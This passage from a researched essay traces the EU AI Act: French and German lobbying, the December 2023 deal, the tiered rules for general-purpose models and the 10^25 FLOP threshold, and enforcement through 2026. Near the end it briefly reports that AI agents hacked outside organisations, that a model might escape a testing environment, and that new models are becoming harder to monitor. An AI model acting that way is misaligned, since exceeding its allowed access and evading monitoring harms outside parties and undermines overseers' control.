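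Industrial policy is a plausible explanation too. France's public investment bank invested in Mistral's first two funding rounds, according to Electron Libre's *The BPI's Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI*, so the French state had a financial interest in the company as well as a political one. The state had also been funding a national AI programme since 2018, five years before Mistral existed. If ministers already wanted a French competitor to OpenAI, Mistral only had to persuade them that the rules would hinder it.

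France was also sceptical of parts of the Act that did not obviously affect Mistral. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* describes a French document of 24 November 2023 that sought to keep some biometric searches available to the police. This suggests that the government wanted to preserve its freedom to act more generally, although its reasons for resisting limits on police may have differed from its reasons for resisting rules on models.

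The fullest academic comparison of the two countries is Haziyev's *Negotiating the EU AI Act* (2025), a master's thesis from the University of Vienna. Haziyev traces France's position to its centralised state and its wish for strategic independence from foreign technology. He traces Germany's to federalism, an economy built on coordination between business and the state, and a strong concern with rights and legal certainty. He also considers company pressure a factor, writing that Aleph Alpha pressured the German government and that France was protecting national champions.

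These traditions help explain why the two governments disagreed about biometric surveillance, which Germany wanted to restrict far more tightly. They explain less about the governments' positions on foundation models, because two very different traditions led to the same non-paper. Something the countries shared in 2023 probably mattered more, and an obvious candidate is that each had a promising domestic developer. Haziyev relied on press reports, public statements and published analyses, and acknowledges that these may miss private bargaining. The thesis therefore cannot establish how much the companies' lobbying mattered.

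The start-ups probably did not do this alone. Italy also signed the non-paper, although neither company was Italian. A source with knowledge of the talks told Corporate Europe Observatory that Germany was increasingly supporting the French position, so France may have influenced Germany as much as Aleph Alpha did. European policymakers also faced American pressure. The group credits POLITICO with reporting that the US government sent them suggested edits in August 2023, including one that the outside experts who checked foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent.

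Mistral and Aleph Alpha probably gave sympathetic governments a specific argument, and made it more urgent by presenting themselves as the firms that would suffer under binding rules for models. The evidence does not show that France or Germany would have accepted such rules without the companies' lobbying.

### The talks with Microsoft

Mistral had argued partly for European independence from American technology. In February 2024, less than three months after the political agreement, it announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would invest €15 million and offer Mistral's models to its customers, and Mistral would get access to Microsoft's computing power. According to the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, many people who had worked on the Act then recalled that the American companies had lobbied less towards the end of the talks. Some Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission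 to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft.

In June, Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that the talks had taken "some months of work". Bertuzzi concluded that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while lobbying to soften the Act. Smith's phrase is vague, but if the talks began even three months before the announcement, they were under way by late November, when the dispute over foundation models was at its height.

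An overlap does not show that Mistral was lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. Mistral had been attacking the rules since the summer and had strong reasons of its own to do so. In March 2023 Microsoft told the Commission that regulation should address the risk of applications and not the technology, which was also Mistral's view. But in a position paper of 13 October, Microsoft asked for rules that covered "only the most capable category of models". Those rules would have applied to its partner OpenAI and probably spared Mistral, whereas the non-paper rejected such tiers. The stronger criticism is that governments were weighing an argument about European sovereignty without knowing that the company making it was looking for an American partner.

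### Whether the Act threatened the companies' survival

Both chief executives accepted the final law. Mensch told *Le Monde* it was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis said the current version was fine after "significant improvements on the finish line". Their companies' later histories can therefore show whether a European developer could operate under binding rules for models, which the non-paper had opposed, but not how Parliament's June text or the Spanish draft would have affected the two companies.

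By May 2026 Mistral had 1,000 employees, a valuation of €12 billion and a target of €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year, as Mensch told the Assemblée nationale. Five people worked on compliance with the AI Act, data protection law and copyright law, which Mensch called irritating but affordable. In October 2026 Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The company was still objecting to the Act in 2025, when it joined Airbus and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML in asking the Commission to pause it for two years (MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*).

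Aleph Alpha did much worse. The Bloomberg article in Fortune reported in January 2025 that well-financed start-ups in Germany and Britain had "sputtered or stopped making major models". It did not name Aleph Alpha, but the description fits, because the company had moved away from competing on large models. The Act is an unlikely cause, because its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. Bloomberg pointed to the far larger sums available to American rivals. At the time, OpenAI's reported valuation was $157 billion and Mistral's was about $6 billion.

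O and Mensch have since shifted their argument to future companies. O told the 2026 inquiry that the rules for powerful models were a problem for small firms but not for a company with Mistral's funding, and asked whether anyone could have founded Mistral after the Act. Mensch said that a new entrepreneur facing so many overlapping laws would be tempted to leave for the United States.

This is a better argument than the claim of mortal danger, since fixed compliance costs are a bigger burden for a small company. But the heaviest duties apply to models trained with more computing power than most small companies can afford. O answered that training very powerful models will become cheaper, so smaller developers will cross the threshold. He may be right, but when the inquiry's rapporteur asked him which articles of the Act caused the trouble, he said he could not remember exactly.

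## The agreement of 8 December and the law that followed

The final session opened at three in the afternoon on Wednesday 6 December and ran until one the next afternoon. On the Wednesday, Council staff posted an agreement on the Council's website by mistake, then quickly took it down. During the 22-hour session the negotiators settled the rules for foundation models, which had nearly wrecked the talks in November. They could not agree on police use of facial recognition, so they stopped to rest. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* quotes one participant as telling Reuters, "We cannot go on like that." The talks resumed at nine on Friday morning and ended in a deal shortly before midnight.

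These times, from Agence Europe, add up to just under 37 hours of negotiation. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, announced "no less than 37 hours" in *The European AI Act is here!* (2023). The news agency AFP counted 36 in a report that Manila Bulletin published as *EU strikes deal on landmark AI law* (2023), and Bertuzzi (2024) gave the same figure for Euractiv. The difference is probably rounding, since talks that ended at half past eleven would have lasted 36 and a half hours. All these figures leave out the 20-hour pause, which brings the whole session to nearly 57 hours.

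### The rules for models

The deal on models was close to the compromise the Commission had circulated in November, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*, written during the last day's talks. It kept two tiers. It also kept the codes that France, Germany and Italy had asked for, but as an aid to following binding rules rather than a substitute for them.

Article 53 of the published law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets out the lower tier. Every developer of a GPAI model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. In the recruitment example, OpenAI would have to tell the small firm enough about GPT-4's abilities and limits for the firm to meet its own duties for high-risk systems.

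Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. Developers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Agence Europe's December summary listed energy reporting among these duties, but the final law makes energy consumption part of the technical documentation for GPAI models generally.

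Codes of practice come in Article 56. Signing one is voluntary, and a developer that signs can use the code to show that it complies. A developer that refuses has the same legal duties and must show compliance some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the first code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Open models got a partial exemption. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights (the trained values of its parameters) and information about its architecture and use, is exempt from the two documentation duties. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The split is logical because outsiders can examine published weights but cannot read the training data from them. Models with systemic risk get no exemption, however open they are. In December,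 Agence Europe had described a broader exemption, covering open models unless they posed a systemic risk or their developer marketed a high-risk system.

### Which models cross the threshold

Under Article 51 (European Commission, *Article 51*), a model falls into the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs in total.

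The threshold is a total number of operations. A cluster of chips that sustained 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second would reach it after about 116 days. Agence Europe made the common mistake of calling the threshold a measure of computing speed.

Engineers estimate the total for a language model with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, which gives two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, which brings the total to six. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.)

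| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10<sup>25</sup>? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model in the table would also cross it if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The result therefore depends on both the model's size and the amount of training data, and a developer can usually tell before training starts whether a model will cross the threshold.

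Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can challenge the presumption by arguing that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The first three criteria listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII* are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the training compute.

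This arrangement also settled the November argument over who should choose the criteria. Parliament got them written into the Act. The Commission can update the threshold, but it does so through delegated acts, the procedure Parliament preferred, as Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* shows.

### Facial recognition and national security

The negotiators spent Friday discussing what the police and security services could do with AI. The hardest issue was real-time remote biometric identification, in which software compares the faces in live camera footage with a database. Parliament wanted to ban it in public places, while the governments wanted to keep it for law enforcement.

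They agreed on a ban with exceptions. According to Agence Europe, the police may use the technology to prevent terrorist attacks, and to find victims or people suspected of crimes on a fixed list. They need prior authorisation and must assess the risk to fundamental rights. In an emergency, they may also deploy a high-risk AI tool that has not yet passed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. The Act does not cover military and defence uses, even when a contractor carries them out.

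Parliament did secure several other bans. Companies may not build facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or surveillance cameras. The deal also prohibited emotion recognition at work and in schools, social scoring, and systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities.

Breton listed real-time facial recognition among the "well-calibrated bans", with "a small number" of exemptions. Agence Europe called the outcome a victory for the Council. Both were describing the same clauses, but Agence Europe's reading is closer to how the negotiation went, because Parliament had started from a full ban. Although the overall result looks like a trade, with Parliament prevailing on models and the Council on policing, neither account describes one, and the negotiators had provisionally closed the chapter on models before Friday's talks began.

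### Volpicelli's account and the published law

Four days after the deal, Gian Volpicelli explained it in an interview for Digital Future Daily, one of POLITICO's American newsletters. *What's actually happening with Europe's big AI law* (Robertson, 2023) is the fullest surviving example here of POLITICO's own reporting on the agreement. No official text was available at the time, so comparing the interview with the published law is a fair test of what a well-informed reporter could know.

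Volpicelli said that the negotiators had replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI with systemic risk". He was right that they had dropped the old term, but the new one was "general-purpose AI model", and the label "systemic risk" applies only to the upper tier of these models. A reader who relied on his version might have concluded that less powerful models had no duties.

He was more accurate about the criteria. He named computing power, the number of domains in which a model is useful, the number of users (business users in particular) and performance at certain tasks. Annex XIII contains versions of all four, and presumes a high impact on the market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. His list couldn't show their order of importance, however, and in the final law only compute triggers the presumption of high-impact capabilities. He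 also suggested that excellence at a single task might make a system a systemic risk in that area. The Act has no such category and instead compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

The interview also covers motives, which no legal text records. Volpicelli pointed out that members of Parliament faced an election in June 2024 and could not easily tell voters that their AI law did not apply to ChatGPT. He thought the result far better for France than the earlier proposals from Parliament and the Spanish presidency.

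Volpicelli said the Spaniards would tell you that "99 percent of the text is more or less agreed upon", while "a symphony of backlash" was coming from Paris, reaching up to President Macron. The 99 percent is his paraphrase of the Spanish view, not a figure from a named official, but it proved fairly accurate. Bertuzzi reported that governments tried to influence the law's preamble during the technical work because the negotiators had already locked the operative parts. According to a source in Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, there were few last-minute changes. Paris was right, however, that the governments still had to approve the text.

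### French resistance until February

Belgium took over the Council presidency in January 2024 and offered the governments a take-it-or-leave-it text. According to Bertuzzi, France tried to delay the ambassadors' vote and looked for allies to help it win concessions or reject the deal.

It lost Germany first, on 30 January, when the digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced that Berlin would support the agreement, which he called "an acceptable compromise" (Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Germany announces support for agreement on AI Act*). According to Bertuzzi, this was because Wissing had become isolated within the governing coalition. Italy had no leading AI start-up to protect and held the presidency of the G7, where AI was a major topic, so it chose not to obstruct the agreement.

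The French government was divided as well. The economy ministry disliked the deal, but the culture ministry wanted protection for copyright holders, and the interior ministry was content with the exceptions for the police. Friday's concessions on facial recognition had so given the interior ministry a reason to accept Thursday's rules for AI models.

The ambassadors approved the Act unanimously on 2 February. Foo wrote for Reuters that France dropped its opposition "after securing strict conditions" on business secrets and the administrative burden of high-risk systems, which makes the conditions sound like amendments. Bertuzzi presents them as French wishes for how the EU would apply the law, including reconsidering the threshold for systemic risk. This fits better with the report of few late changes. France could still pursue those wishes because the Commission had about 20 pieces of secondary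 legislation to write.

Parliament gave its approval on 13 March and the Council followed in May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### Verdicts from industry and rights groups

DigitalEurope, a trade association for technology companies, complained that the late addition of rules for foundation models had overturned an approach based on the uses of AI. The three governments had made the same argument in November, and the law does depart from the Commission's original design. Volpicelli also reported that some European companies feared investors would pull back, and thought American firms might become slower to release their newest products in the EU, where Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, was not yet available.

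Fortune (2023) reported on 11 December that Mistral had raised €385 million at a valuation of $2 billion, in a round led by two American venture capital firms. The investors had presumably decided before they knew the outcome of the talks, so the round does not show what they thought of the final rules, only that the prospect of regulation had not deterred them.

Rights groups were mostly unhappy about the other half of the deal. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, objected that the EU was taking steps to legalise live facial recognition in public. The German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU’s AI Act* also reported disappointment among civil society groups, and noted that officials still had to settle the exact wording. The objection is strong when the deal is compared with Parliament's position, but less clear-cut when it is compared with having no Act, because the law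 also imposes limits and requires prior authorisation where some countries had no specific rules.

### What applies now

The duties for GPAI models have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could not enforce them, and its AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. Like the observation period that France, Germany and Italy had proposed, that year was free of sanctions, but the duties were already binding and the date from which sanctions could be imposed was fixed in advance.

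That date was 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand information, request access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The better-known maximum of €35 million or 7%, which Fortune (2024) gave for the Act in general, applies to prohibited practices.

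The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Soon afterwards, the EU began looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. This is hard to settle because the Act's duties are written mainly for models on the market, and a model under test may not be on the market yet.

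In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The amendment also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

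For now, this reverses the Commission's 2021 proposal. In the recruitment example, at the end of 2026 OpenAI has binding duties that the Commission can enforce, while the small firm has another year before its high-risk duties begin.

### Whether compute still tracks capability

The negotiators chose training compute because a developer can calculate it in advance and, in 2023, the most capable models were generally those that had used the most. That relationship has weakened. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that the total includes the later stages of training. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*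 (IT之家, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed a large part of the recent gains in capability to better algorithms.

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold corresponds to a higher level of capability. If developers learn to get the same result from half the compute, a model that once needed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations needs only 7.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and the presumption no longer covers it even though it is just as capable. Older, weaker models that used more compute are still covered. Kutterer had predicted this problem in 2024.

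The disclosure weakens the case for the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations less than the case for higher ones. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is below 10<sup>26</sup> but uses five times the EU's threshold, and Anthropic did not publish how many of its models fall below 10<sup>25</sup>. McCandlish said that relying on 10<sup>26</sup> alone had left an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face outside regulation. IT之家 reports that Anthropic supported 10<sup>26</sup> as a starting point in California's AI safety law, SB 53, but has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> since June 2026. The recommendation is not obviously self-serving, because McCandlish expects the lower threshold to burden Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which he believes train less efficiently.

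Kaplan's article discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so a limit based on loss alone could miss abilities that matter for safety.

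The Commission can designate a model for its capabilities or lower the compute threshold, so the Act does not depend entirely on compute. Both powers require good information. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, The Future Society and other groups said that the most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them, including the compute figures.
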